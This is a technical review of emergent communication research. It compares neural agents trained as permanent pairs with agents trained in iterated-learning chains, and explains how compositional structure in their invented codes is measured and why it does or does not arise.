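# Iterated learning versus training in pairs: when neural agents develop compositional languages

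## Signalling games, structured codes and how structure is scored

Emergent communication research studies how artificial agents, usually neural networks, develop their own communication system. The agents start without a shared language and play a game that rewards them only when one correctly interprets the other's messages. Over many rounds, initially meaningless symbols acquire a use. Linguists treat such systems as models of how human language might have begun. Machine-learning researchers hope to build networks that can describe things absent from their training data.

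Much of this work concerns compositionality, the property of human language by which the meaning of an expression follows from the meanings of its parts and the way they combine. *Deep neural networks and humans both benefit from compositional language structure* (Galke, Ram and Raviv, 2024) gives the example of "white horse", which anyone who knows "white" and "horse" can work out, whereas the German word for a white horse, "Schimmel", contains neither the German for "white" nor the German for "horse". Networks that invent a code only to succeed at a game often end up with something closer to a long list of words like "Schimmel". *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2020) reported that much more structure appeared when new networks repeatedly learned the code from their predecessors. Judging that claim, and the rival claim that networks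 can develop structure without being replaced, requires some agreement about what structure is and how to measure it.

### The referential game

The usual task is a referential game, a variant of the signalling game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues, 2018) uses a version in which a speaker network receives a target object and sends a short string of symbols from a fixed alphabet. A listener network receives the string and several candidate objects, including the target, and picks one. Both networks receive a reward of 1 if the listener picks the target and 0 otherwise. The speaker does not receive the other candidates, and the two networks share no weights.

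Objects in these games are normally bundles of attributes. Ren and colleagues used two attributes with eight possible values each, which makes 64 objects. In a stricter variant, the reconstruction game, the listener sees no candidates and has to state the value of every attribute from the message alone. In *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization*, Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya (2026) had two large language models play the game without changing their weights. They point out that the referential game turns into the reconstruction game as the list of candidates grows towards the full set of objects. The length of the list matters because a vague message can succeed when there are few candidates.

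In this literature, a language is a mapping from meanings to messages. Brighton and Kirby (2006) set out this view for simulated learners in *Understanding Linguistic Evolution by Visualizing the Emergence of Topographic Mappings*. It carries over directly to neural networks, where a trained speaker's language is the list of every object and the message the speaker sends when shown it.

Two networks can arrive at such a list in different ways. A pair, or dyad, is a speaker and a listener that train together from start to finish, both updated to improve their success at the game. In a transmission chain, new networks in each generation learn from the previous generation's messages, use the language with each other, and produce messages for the next generation. Iterated learning is any process in which each learner acquires a behaviour from someone who acquired it the same way.

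### Four objects and 256 languages

Ren and colleagues include a toy world small enough to check by hand. It has four objects (blue box, blue circle, red box, red circle) and four messages (aa, ab, ba, bb). Any object can take any message, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 possible languages.

In 24 of them (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) each object has its own message. These languages are unambiguous, so a listener who knows the language never has to guess. Eight of the 24 are also compositional, meaning that one letter stands for the colour and the other for the shape. There are eight because a compositional language involves three choices with two options each: which position carries colour, which letter means blue, and which letter means box. The other 16 unambiguous languages are holistic, meaning that the parts of the message do not line up with the parts of the meaning.

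That leaves 232 ambiguous languages. Four are fully degenerate and use a single message for every object. The other 228 are partly degenerate and use the same message for some objects but not all.

| Object | Compositional | Holistic | Partly degenerate (colour only) | Degenerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue box | aa | ba | aa | aa |
| blue circle | ab | ab | aa | aa |
| red box | ba | aa | bb | aa |
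| red circle | bb | bb | bb | aa |

The holistic example is partly regular. Its second letter reliably marks shape, with "a" for boxes and "b" for circles, but the meaning of its first letter depends on the shape, so "b" means blue on a box and red on a circle. All 16 holistic languages in a world this small have the same half-regular form. A language with completely unrelated names would need more objects.

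In the toy world, a third of the unambiguous languages are compositional, but the proportion falls sharply as the world grows. For 64 objects and 64 two-symbol messages, the counting formulas in Ren and colleagues' appendix give about 3.3 billion compositional languages among roughly 10<sup>89</sup> unambiguous ones. Two networks that settled on an unambiguous language at random would almost never choose a compositional one, so if compositional languages turn up regularly, something must favour them.

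### Topographic similarity

With more than a handful of objects nobody can judge a language by eye. The most common score is topographic similarity, which Ren and colleagues call topological similarity. Brighton and Kirby supplied the intuition behind it: in a compositional language "nearby meanings tend to map to nearby signals". To compute the score, take every pair of objects $i, j$, measure the distance $d_X^{ij}$ between the two meanings and the distance $d_M^{ij}$ between their two messages, and correlate the two lists:

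$$\rho = \frac{\sum_{i<j}\left(d_X^{ij}-\bar d_X\right)\left(d_M^{ij}-\bar d_M\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i<j}\left(d_X^{ij}-\bar d_X\right)^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_{i<j}\left(d_M^{ij}-\bar d_M\right)^2}}$$

The bars denote averages over all pairs. The simplest distance is the Hamming distance, the number of places in which two items differ. For the messages, many papers instead use edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. Many papers correlate ranks rather than raw values. Neither choice affects the examples here.

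Four objects make six pairs.

| Pair of objects | Meaning distance | Compositional | Holistic | Colour only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue box, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| red box, red circle | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| blue box, red box | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| blue circle, red circle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| blue box, red circle | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| blue circle, red box | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

For the compositional language the message distances equal the meaning distances in every row, so the correlation is 1.

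For the holistic language both lists contain four 1s and two 2s. Both therefore have an average of 4/3, and the deviations from it are −1/3 for each 1 and +2/3 for each 2. In four rows a 2 stands opposite a 1, and each of those rows contributes −2/9 to the numerator. In the other two rows a 1 stands opposite a 1, which contributes +1/9 each. The numerator is −8/9 + 2/9 = −2/3. The squared deviations in each list sum to 4/3, so the denominator is also 4/3, and

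$$\rho = \frac{-2/3}{4/3} = -0.5$$

Ren and colleagues print 0.5 for this language. The distances they use in their experiments (negative cosine similarity for objects, edit distance for messages) also give −0.5, so the most likely explanation is a missing minus sign. The average score provides an independent check. The 16 holistic languages each score −0.5 and the eight compositional languages each score 1, so the 24 unambiguous languages average exactly zero, as a random one-to-one assignment should. The error does not affect their experiments, but readers who rely on the printed value will think holistic languages score better than they do.

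The colour-only language shows a weakness in the measure. Its message distances are 0 for two objects of the same colour and 2 otherwise. The average is again 4/3, the numerator is +4/3, and the denominator is the square root of 4/3 × 16/3, which is 8/3. The score is therefore +0.5, a full point higher than the score of a language that distinguishes every object, even though the colour-only language cannot distinguish a box from a circle.

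This happens because objects that share a message, such as two blue ones, are already close in meaning. Sharing a message puts them at distance zero, which fits the pattern the correlation measures. If the objects that share a message have nothing in common (blue box with red circle, blue circle with red box), the score falls to −1, although there are still two distinct messages. The effect grows with the number of attributes. With three two-valued attributes, a language that names two of them perfectly and omits the third scores 0.73. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that topographic similarity alone cannot separate compositional languages from highly degenerate ones. Researchers have to check expressivity, a language's capacity to give different meanings different messages, in another way, such as by counting distinct messages or making the game harder.

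Partly degenerate languages are common. When Lazaridou and colleagues limited messages to two symbols, their networks used only 31 messages for 363 concepts, but still picked the right object from five candidates 92% of the time. In another of their games, the networks saw images of coloured shapes, and the listener chose between two candidates. The speaker settled on five messages, one for each colour, and ignored shape. The success rate was 90%, which is what colour alone should give. With five equally common colours, the two candidates differ in colour about 80% of the time, and the listener can guess correctly in half of the remaining cases.

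A score below 1 is also hard to interpret without a reference point. In one of Anand and colleagues' games, an object is a string of four letters from an eight-letter alphabet, and a message is twelve binary symbols, so each letter can have its own block of three. A perfect code with this structure scores only about 0.50, because replacing one letter may change one symbol of its block or all three. Their other game has too few symbols for separate blocks, so the systematic solution is to read the object as a number in base six and write that number in binary. A perfect version of this code scores 0.18. Anand and colleagues therefore report each score as a fraction of the perfect code's score on the same objects, and never compare scores across the two games.

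Zero is also an unsafe baseline, because a modest positive score may have nothing to do with communication. Lazaridou and colleagues found that untrained speakers, whose weights are random, already send somewhat similar messages for similar objects, since similar inputs to a network tend to produce similar outputs.

### Positional disentanglement

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, wanted a score tied to a more specific idea of structure, in which each position in the message carries information about one attribute only. Their measure, positional disentanglement or PosDis, uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy $H(s_j)$ is the uncertainty about which symbol will appear in position $j$. The mutual information $I(s_j; a)$ is the part of that uncertainty that disappears once one knows attribute $a$. For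 each position, find the attribute $a_1$ with the highest mutual information and the runner-up $a_2$, then average the normalised gap over the $L$ positions:

$$\text{PosDis} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\frac{I(s_j;a_1^j)-I(s_j;a_2^j)}{H(s_j)}$$

Positions that always hold the same symbol have zero entropy and drop out.

In the compositional toy language, the first letter carries one bit about colour and none about shape, and the second letter does the reverse. Both gaps are 1, so PosDis is 1. In the holistic language, the second letter carries one bit about shape, so its gap is 1. The first letter, taken alone, carries no information about either attribute, so its gap is 0. PosDis is 0.5 because the second letter still encodes shape, even though the overall scrambling of distances made topographic similarity −0.5.

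The colour-only language gets a perfect PosDis score of 1, because both of its letters depend only on colour and the formula has no penalty for an attribute that no position expresses. PosDis is therefore even more lenient than topographic similarity towards partially degenerate languages.

PosDis also penalises variable word order. Chaabouni and colleagues built miniature languages to show this. In one, the symbols 0 to 3 always name the first attribute and 4 to 7 always name the second, but their positions vary. Its PosDis is only 0.43, although a reader could decode any message symbol by symbol. Bag-of-symbols disentanglement, a companion measure that counts symbols and ignores their order, gives the same language a perfect 1. Topographic similarity gives it 0.75, the same as another miniature language that relies heavily on position.

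Human languages would do poorly on such tests. In the thesis *Information Structure in Mappings*, which incorporates a 2023 paper with Kenny Smith, Conklin (2025) argues that topographic similarity and PosDis measure regularity, which is narrower than compositionality. Synonyms and free word order give similar meanings dissimilar messages, yet languages with both remain compositional. Gilberti, Storks and Dai (2025), in *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication*, add examples from word formation. English "sang" marks the past tense with a vowel in the middle of the root, and the Spanish ending "-amos" expresses person, number and tense at once. Scores based on one symbol per attribute count such forms as disorder. High scores on these measures are therefore decent evidence of structure if the language is also unambiguous, but low scores are much weaker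 evidence that structure is absent.

### Held-out accuracy

The third common measure ignores the form of the messages and tests what the networks can do with them. Researchers keep some combinations of attributes out of training and then check whether the networks communicate about them successfully. In the example that Chaabouni and colleagues give, the networks train on blue triangles and red circles and meet blue circles only in the test. A speaker with a compositional language can assemble the new message from familiar parts, and a listener can take it apart again. With a list of arbitrary names neither has anything to go on. (The four-object world is too small for this test, since after three objects a learner can find the fourth message by elimination.)

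Held-out accuracy depends on the game as well as on the language. The five-message colour code of Lazaridou and colleagues reached 89.9% on new images, almost the same as in training, because two candidates seldom share a colour. Listeners can also exploit accidental clues. In the four-letter game of Anand and colleagues, blind guessing succeeds 12.5% of the time, but a listener who notices that repeated blocks in the message must correspond to repeated letters in the object would reach 59% without knowing what any block means. Only accuracy above that level is evidence of a shared code. Accuracy also depends on the variety of the training examples. Chaabouni and colleagues sampled 10,000 objects from worlds of different sizes, then trained on 90% of each sample and tested on the rest. Accuracy on the unseen combinations was 92.7% when the sample covered the whole world and 22.8% when it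 covered a quarter of it.

The harder problem is that held-out accuracy and the structure scores often disagree. In one setting, Chaabouni and colleagues found that languages with more than 98% held-out accuracy had PosDis values from 0.02 to 0.72 and topographic similarities from 0.11 to 0.64. They concluded that networks can generalise without compositionality. Conklin found a similar pattern with 15,625 simple sentence meanings. The largest networks got 97.5% of randomly held-out meanings right, but their languages had a topographic similarity of 0.14 and a PosDis of 0.08, compared with 0.62 and 1 for a perfectly regular language. Conklin draws the opposite conclusion, that the languages must be compositional with a lot of variation, because no arbitrary list could serve for so many unseen meanings.

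Much of this dispute is over the definition of compositionality. Conklin takes generalisation as its sign, so held-out accuracy cannot be evidence of a separate property. Chaabouni and colleagues require identifiable parts, and they looked for them in two languages that both generalised to more than 99% of new combinations. They scrambled the symbols in all positions but one and counted how often the listener still recovered an attribute. In the language with a PosDis of 0.70, the listener recovered one attribute 89% of the time from the third symbol alone and the other 68% of the time from the second alone, while the first symbol helped to settle doubtful cases. This is recognisably a compositional code, although the positions do not separate the attributes perfectly. In the language with a PosDis of 0.05, the listener recovered neither attribute more than 8% of the time from any single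 symbol, so individual positions did not stand for parts of the meaning.

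## What joint training does to a pair of networks

The usual set-up in this field is a permanent pair of networks. *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution* (Galke, Ram and Raviv, 2022) lists fifteen neural experiments, nine of which used only one speaker and one listener. Joint training, which updates both networks together, often produces near-perfect scores. These scores don't show whether the pair's code has any structure, which depends on what the updates favour and what they leave unconstrained.

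### One training step

Suppose the world has eight colours and eight shapes, and a message consists of two symbols from an alphabet of eight. The speaker receives a blue circle as a row of sixteen numbers, all 0 except for a 1 in the slots for blue and circle. It computes a probability for each possible first symbol and draws one according to those probabilities. It then does the same for the second symbol, taking the first into account. The listener reads the message, scores every candidate object, converts the scores into probabilities and picks an object. Both networks receive a reward $R$ of 1 if the listener picks the blue circle and 0 otherwise.

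The random draw makes the speaker hard to train. Networks normally learn by backpropagation, which calculates how a slight change in each weight would change the error. A slight change in the speaker's weights usually leaves the drawn symbol as it was, so the listener's error gives backpropagation nothing to work with. The most common way round this is REINFORCE, a method that Ronald Williams published in 1992, which adjusts the probabilities of messages rather than the messages themselves. Ren and colleagues use it for both networks. If $\theta_A$ stands for the speaker's weights and $\theta_B$ for the listener's, the updates follow

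$$\nabla_{\theta_A} J = \mathbb{E}\left[R\,\nabla \log p_A(m\mid x)\right] + \lambda_A \nabla H\left[p_A(m\mid x)\right]$$

$$\nabla_{\theta_B} J = \mathbb{E}\left[R\,\nabla \log p_B(\bar c\mid m, C)\right] + \lambda_B \nabla H\left[p_B(\bar c\mid m, C)\right]$$

where $x$ is the target, $m$ the message, $C$ the set of candidates and $\bar c$ the listener's pick. The first term in each line raises the probability of whatever the network has just done, but only if the round succeeded. The second term is a bonus for entropy $H$, with a small weight $\lambda$. It keeps the probabilities spread out, so that the network goes on trying alternatives instead of committing itself too early.

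A small example shows how strong the first term can be. Suppose that, for a given object, a speaker keeps one score for each of four messages and converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax. Each message starts with a probability of 25%. The speaker sends "ab", and the untrained listener happens to guess correctly. The gradient is +0.75 for the score of "ab" and −0.25 for each of the others. The entropy term contributes nothing because the probabilities start out even. After one update with a step size of 1, this lucky guess has almost doubled the probability that the speaker will use "ab" for the object again, from 25% to 48%.

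After a failed round, $R$ is zero and the first term vanishes. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) still train their speakers this way, so a failed round leaves the speaker unchanged. Chaabouni and colleagues subtract the running average reward from $R$, so that a failure lowers the probability of the message that led to it. But they train the listener by supervised learning, since the right answer is available after every round.

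The main alternative is Gumbel-softmax, which replaces the random draw with a smooth approximation. If the speaker gives symbol $k$ the probability $p_k$, the method adds random noise $g_k$ from a Gumbel distribution to each log-probability and computes

$$y_k = \frac{\exp\left((\log p_k + g_k)/\tau\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left((\log p_j + g_j)/\tau\right)}$$

The formula produces a blend of symbols, weighted most heavily toward the one with the largest $\log p_k + g_k$. Picking that symbol alone would be an exact random draw from the speaker's probabilities. The blend gets closer to a single symbol as the temperature $\tau$ falls. Because the formula is smooth, backpropagation can run from the listener's error through the message to the speaker's weights.

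REINFORCE gives gradient estimates that are correct on average but noisy, while Gumbel-softmax gives steadier estimates that are slightly wrong because it approximates a discrete message with a continuous one. Chaabouni and colleagues chose REINFORCE for the speaker because earlier work had found that it converged more reliably with a supervised listener. Toquebiau and colleagues object on principle to letting gradients pass between agents, since real speakers learn only from what they can observe.

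### Every unambiguous code earns the same reward

None of these updates refers to the internal structure of the messages. Suppose a code gives each of the 64 objects its own message and the listener decodes it perfectly. Shuffling the messages among the objects, and the listener's interpretations to match, leaves the expected reward at 1 because the listener still picks the right object every time. The entropy bonus also stays the same, because it depends on how evenly the speaker spreads its probabilities, not on which message gets which probability. Shuffling can turn any unambiguous code into any other, so all of them earn the highest possible reward.

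*Improving Compositional Generalization Using Iterated Learning and Simplicial Embeddings* (2023) explains that a representation can match the underlying attributes one to one, and so contain all the information about them, without supporting generalisation to new combinations. For that, its structure must also match that of the attributes, which a measure of information cannot detect.

The previous section gave the number of codes that tie in a world of this size, and the arithmetic behind it is short. A compositional code for this world requires a choice of which position carries colour (2 options), an assignment of eight symbols to the eight colours (8! = 40,320 options) and an assignment of eight symbols to the eight shapes (another 40,320). An unambiguous code only has to assign 64 messages to 64 objects in some order. The totals are

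$$2 \times (8!)^2 \approx 3.3 \times 10^{9} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 64! \approx 1.3 \times 10^{89}$$

so about one unambiguous code in 4 × 10<sup>79</sup> is compositional. Relaxing the definition slightly makes little difference. Counting every code that becomes compositional after swapping two messages adds at most 6.6 trillion.

Training does not pick an unambiguous code at random. The weights that convert "blue" into symbols are used for all eight blue objects, so an update after a round about a blue circle also changes what the speaker would send for a blue box. Ren's thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) connects such effects to the simplicity bias of neural networks, their tendency to learn simple mappings sooner than complicated ones. The codes that pairs produce also rule out random choice, because random unambiguous codes have an average topographic similarity of zero,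 whereas ordinary pairs in the two experiments discussed below average between 0.14 and 0.22.

The count therefore supports only the conclusion that success at the game cannot explain why a pair would end up with a compositional code rather than another unambiguous one. Any preference for compositional codes has to come from the way networks learn, and it is unclear how much of that preference survives joint training.

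### Perfect scores with three different codes

*Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known demonstration that pairs can succeed without developing a structured language. In its game, an answering network receives an object as input. The object has a colour, a shape and a style, each with four possible values, which makes 64 objects. A questioning network does not receive the object but has to identify two of its attributes, such as colour and style. In each of two rounds, it sends one symbol and receives one in reply. Both networks get a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −10 for a wrong one. The pairs trained with REINFORCE on 80% of the objects.

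Kottur and colleagues ran the game under three sets of restrictions, and the pairs reached 100% accuracy on the training objects in all three. When each network had 64 symbols, the answering network's replies mostly didn't depend on the questions. Its two replies together formed an arbitrary name for the whole object, and some objects had several names. On new objects, the pair reported both attributes correctly only 25.6% of the time.

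Kottur and colleagues then cut the vocabularies to three questions and twelve answers, exactly enough for one symbol per attribute and one per value, but the networks did not use them that way. The questioning network conveyed the whole task with its first symbol, and the answering network used its two replies jointly to pick out one of the sixteen possible pairs of values, so a given reply meant different things in different tasks and rounds. Accuracy on new objects was 38.5%. Each question came to stand for one attribute, and each answer for one value of it, only after the researchers reduced the answers to four symbols and erased the answering network's memory between rounds. Accuracy then rose to 74.4%.

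The training scores were identical although the codes were very different, as expected from the shuffling argument. The exact accuracies deserve less weight because they seem to come from only 78 test cases (thirteen held-out objects in each of six tasks), with 20, 30 and 58 correct answers. The pairs also had only about 51 objects to learn from, few enough to memorise.

### Co-adaptation and the overfitted listener

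Joint training also leads to co-adaptation, which the reward alone does not reveal. The speaker drifts towards messages that this particular listener already decodes correctly, and the listener drifts towards the interpretations that this particular speaker's messages require. A lucky guess like those described above can become a fixed habit within a few rounds, and later habits have to fit around it. A newcomer who had to learn the code from a limited number of examples might struggle with these accidental habits, but no newcomer ever joins a permanent pair, so the difficulty does not affect the pair. Galke and colleagues add that modern networks, unlike people, have enough capacity to memorise a partner's idiosyncratic code. In Ren and colleagues' comparison, the pairs that never underwent a reset had the lowest topographic similarity.

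Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, made the idea precise for the reconstruction game. Both networks try to minimise the same loss, the average of $-\log \rho(x \mid m)$, where $\rho(x \mid m)$ is the probability that the listener gives to the correct object $x$ after reading $m$. Now imagine an ideal listener that knows the speaker's habits completely. Bayes' rule fixes the probability $\rho^*(x \mid m)$ that it would give to each object. Writing $\log\rho$ as $\log\rho^* - \log(\rho^*/\rho)$ and taking averages splits the loss into two parts:

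$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \rho(x\mid m)\right] = \underbrace{H(X\mid M)}_{\text{information}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_m\, D_{KL}\left(\rho^*(\cdot\mid m)\,\|\,\rho(\cdot\mid m)\right)}_{\text{co-adaptation}}$$

The information part is the uncertainty about the object that remains even for the ideal listener. In the four-object world it is zero for both the compositional and holistic codes, and one bit for the colour-only code, since each message leaves two equally likely objects. The co-adaptation part measures how far the actual listener falls short of the ideal one. Only this part can favour a code that is easy to learn, because it is larger when the listener has not yet mastered the code. As the listener learns every training message, the co-adaptation part shrinks towards zero on the training objects whatever the code, and the pressure on the speaker to use an easily learned code fades.

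Rita and colleagues tested this with objects that had six attributes of ten values each, training the networks on 4,000 of the million possible objects. To estimate the two parts of the loss, they periodically froze the pair and trained a fresh listener on the speaker's messages to approximate the ideal listener. The information part fell close to zero on both training and test objects. The co-adaptation part kept falling on the training objects but rose on the test objects, the standard sign of overfitting.

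They then changed how the listener learned. In some runs they kept the pair together but applied common remedies for overfitting, such as weight decay, which penalises large weights. In others they reset the listener after every update of the speaker and retrained it, either for a fixed number of steps or until its performance on a separate set of objects stopped improving.

| Listener during training | Held-out accuracy | Topographic similarity |
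|---|---|---|
| Permanent, standard training | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Permanent, with dropout | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| Permanent, without layer normalisation | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Permanent, with weight decay | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| Permanent, with weight decay and without layer normalisation | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Reset after each update, early stopping | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| Reset after each update, best number of steps | 0.95 | 0.42 |

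Accuracy here is the share of attributes that a fresh listener recovers for new objects after learning the finished code from the training objects. Guessing would give 0.10. The low figure in the first row therefore reflects a defect in the speaker's code, not just in the listener that helped create it. Reset listeners that trained for fewer than about 50 steps learned too little, while those that trained for more than about 250 overfitted and led to codes that generalised about as badly as those of standard pairs.

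These results count against a simple version of the argument for transmission, which holds that permanent pairs are bound to fail. Two changes to the training of a permanent listener raised accuracy from 0.58 to 0.87. But the gain in topographic similarity was modest, and the best results on both measures came from listeners that were reset after every update. Speakers trained with these listeners were not part of a pair in the strict sense, because each update brought a new listener.

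Co-adaptation helps the speaker develop a better code while the listener is still learning, but it becomes harmful once the listener has learned the training messages too well. When Rita and colleagues removed the co-adaptation part of the speaker's loss and left only the information part, accuracy on new objects fell by about 15 points. Remedies like those used on the listener did not bring similar gains when applied to the speaker.

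Resetting the listeners helps more when there is less training data. In a version of the game with photographs of celebrities, it raised accuracy from 0.39 to 0.69 when the networks trained on 1% of the images, but only from 0.94 to 0.97 when they trained on all of them. Topographic similarity did not rise along with accuracy in the image games, so the link between the two is well established only for objects with explicit attributes.

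### Pairs that generalise without a regular code

Chaabouni and colleagues had already questioned whether pairs generalise poorly. They trained pairs on the reconstruction game in worlds with two to four attributes and 4 to 100 values per attribute, usually with ten runs per setting. They kept only the runs with training accuracy above 99.9%. Accuracy on new combinations rose steeply with the size of the world (a rank correlation of 0.86) and was almost perfect in the largest worlds. They warned against drawing conclusions from small worlds such as the one Kottur and colleagues used.

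They then asked whether the pairs with better accuracy on new combinations had more compositional codes. Accuracy correlated significantly with any of three structure scores in only four of 141 settings. However, with ten runs, a rank correlation has to be about 0.8 to pass the threshold they set, so the test could miss weaker correlations. Rita and colleagues suggest that the null result may also arise because standard pairs all overfit to a similar degree, which keeps their scores in a narrow range. When they widened the range by varying the listener's training, accuracy and topographic similarity rose and fell together.

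The codes in the previous section that generalised almost perfectly with a PosDis close to zero are firmer evidence that pairs can generalise without a regular code. But regular codes rarely generalised badly. Of all the codes with a PosDis above 0.5, 90% exceeded 80% accuracy on new combinations.

The number of messages that pairs needed supports the same conclusion without relying on any structure score. A perfectly compositional code can work with only as many possible messages as there are objects. In worlds large enough for generalisation, none of Chaabouni and colleagues' pairs learned even the training objects unless the channel allowed more messages than objects, on average at least 5.9 times as many.

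### Compositional codes with variation

Conklin and Smith (2023), in *Compositionality with Variation Reliably Emerges in Neural Networks*, argue that these codes are in fact compositional. They measured four kinds of variation that standard compositionality scores penalise: synonyms, words with several meanings, flexible word order and fused forms. They scored each from 0 (perfectly regular) to 1 (random).

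The researchers trained 20 pairs of networks at each of three network sizes to describe simple sentences such as "Ollie loves Osgood" in up to six letters from an alphabet of 26. The subject, verb and object each had 25 options. The researchers tested the pairs on randomly held-out sentences and on a harder set whose combinations differed as much as possible from those in training.

| | Random test | Harder test | Mean variation | Topographic similarity | PosDis |
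|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, 250 hidden units | 97.5% | 72.9% | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Pairs, 500 hidden units | 97.7% | 82.1% | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Pairs, 800 hidden units | 97.5% | 81.3% | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Perfectly regular code | | | 0.03 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Random code | | | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All the pairs' codes fell between the regular code and the random one. Even in the small-network code with the freest word order, the verb usually came at the start of the message, the subject in the middle and the object at the end. Early in training, the more regular codes generalised better, but this advantage disappeared once the codes were regular enough for the task. Larger networks produced more variation without generalising any worse, which fits Galke and colleagues' suggestion that networks with ample capacity don't need a regular code.

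In 2022 Galke, Ram and Raviv listed generalisation without compositionality as one way networks differ from people. Conklin and Smith's analysis later persuaded two of them that this mismatch probably never existed (Galke and Raviv, 2024, *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks*).

But the new measures cannot carry the argument alone. The synonymy score, for instance, asks how unpredictable a letter is once one knows a single part of the meaning, such as the subject:

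$$\text{Synonymy} = \frac{H(\text{letter}\mid\text{part of meaning})}{\log(\text{number of letters})}$$

The measure takes this value at the most predictable position in the message and averages it over all parts of the meaning. With an alphabet of 26 letters, a subject that the speaker expresses equally often as "A" and as "B" scores 0.21. The score is the same whether "A" and "B" are interchangeable, as ordinary synonyms like "loves" and "adores" are, or the choice between them depends on the verb and the object.

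The holistic code for four objects in the previous section has one message per object and no synonyms, yet its synonymy score is 0.5 because the letters for "blue" change with the shape. High variation can therefore reflect either natural variety or a tangled code, and the argument for natural variety still depends on the pairs' success with unseen sentences.

### What pairs fail to do

Under standard joint training, pairs do not reliably develop a code in which each attribute has its own position and each value its own symbol. The most regular of Conklin and Smith's 60 runs still had a mean variation of 0.43. Once a pair communicates perfectly, making its code more regular does not increase the reward. Pairs can still develop compositional languages, as the most restricted pair of Kottur and colleagues did. Pairs' codes also have some structure, since they score well above random ones, and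 they generalise, at least in large and varied worlds.

New listeners tend to learn untidy codes more slowly. Chaabouni and colleagues took pairs that generalised well in the world with two attributes of 100 values, froze the speakers and trained new listeners on their messages. The rank correlation between the PosDis of the code and the speed of learning was 0.87 for new listeners of the same design as the old ones, 0.71 for listeners with a tenth of the hidden units and 0.35 for a different type of network. The new listeners also understood new combinations better when the code was more regular, with correlations of 0.80, 0.55 and 0.50 respectively. Joint training had not tested the original pairs in this way, because each listener had trained with its speaker from the start.

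## How a transmission chain of networks works

In a transmission chain, unlike in a permanent pair, newcomers must learn the existing code, and whatever they fail to learn disappears or changes. Linguists simulated such chains long before anyone built them from deep networks, and concluded that structure develops because learners see too little of the language to memorise it.

### Chains before deep learning

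In *Spontaneous evolution of linguistic structure*, Kirby (2001) simulated a chain of speakers without natural selection or any reward for successful communication. The first signals had no structure, but structure developed as the code passed down the chain. In models of this kind, a learner observes signals for some of the meanings, has to invent signals for the rest, and then supplies the examples for the next learner.

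The learners in these models varied widely, but they all led to similar results, as Kirby (2017) notes in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*. Some were symbolic and searched for grammar rules, including Kirby's and the one Brighton (2002) described in *Compositional syntax from cultural transmission*. Others were small networks, far simpler than current ones.

Brighton, Smith and Kirby (2005), in *Language as an evolutionary system*, made the cleanest comparison. They used 64 meanings, each with three features that could take four values. Signals were strings of up to three letters from an alphabet of eight. The learner was a table of association strengths between parts of meanings and parts of signals. Each observation added 1 to the strength between parts that occurred together and subtracted 1 where only one of them occurred. To express a meaning, the learner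 chose the signal with the strongest associations, so it could assemble a signal for a meaning it had never observed.

In 100 runs, every learner observed 100 pairs that included each meaning at least once. In another 100 runs, every learner observed only 32 pairs, drawn at random. With full exposure, the codes stayed as unstructured as they were at the start. With 32 observations, all runs ended in an almost perfectly compositional code. One of these runs produced the following signals:

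| Meaning | Signal in the initial language | Signal in the final language |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 3, 3) | cgg | gef |
| (2, 2, 2) | cbc | fad |
| (2, 3, 3) | fbg | fef |
| (3, 2, 3) | cfh | daf |
| (3, 3, 2) | cfc | ded |
| (3, 3, 3) | db | def |

In the final language, each letter stands for one feature, so a learner who has seen only these six signals can work out that the signal for (1, 2, 2) is "gad".

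Sampling probabilities explain why the two conditions differ so much. On average, 32 random draws cover about 25 of the 64 meanings. A signal that learners can only memorise therefore has about a 40% chance of reaching the next generation and about a 1% chance of lasting five generations. A compositional code has only twelve parts to learn, one for each value of each feature. The chance that 32 draws miss a given value is about 1 in 10,000, so almost every learner can rebuild the whole code.

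Smith, Kirby and Brighton (2003), in *Iterated Learning*, expressed this advantage as a relative stability. If $S_c$ and $S_h$ are the shares of a compositional and a holistic code that survive one generation, then

$$S = \frac{S_c}{S_c + S_h}$$

With 32 observations of the 64 meanings, $S_c$ is almost 1 and $S_h$ is about 0.40, so $S$ is about 0.72. When learners observe every meaning, both shares are 1 and $S$ is 0.5, so neither kind of code has an advantage.

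According to Kirby's 2017 review, the first regularities arise by chance. A few signals whose meanings share a value happen to contain the same letter, and learners extend the pattern to meanings they have not observed. The next learners see more examples of the pattern. Up to a limit, structure develops faster when learners observe less of the language.

This only works if the learner can generalise. Brighton and colleagues also tried a learning rule that did not favour breaking signals into parts, and the codes stayed unstructured even with only 32 observations.

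### Sparse data and structured meanings

Smith and colleagues concluded that compositional languages depend on two conditions. The first is sparse data, which they called a transmission bottleneck. Linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky had cited the limited evidence available to children as a reason to think much of grammar is innate. Smith and colleagues argued that compositional structure arises because this evidence is limited, and that "without this stimulus poverty, compositional language will not emerge".

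The second condition is that learners perceive meanings as structured. A compositional code has an advantage only if objects share features, because shared features let a learner apply what it knows about one object to another. If there are many possible feature values but few objects, the objects seldom share features and the advantage shrinks.

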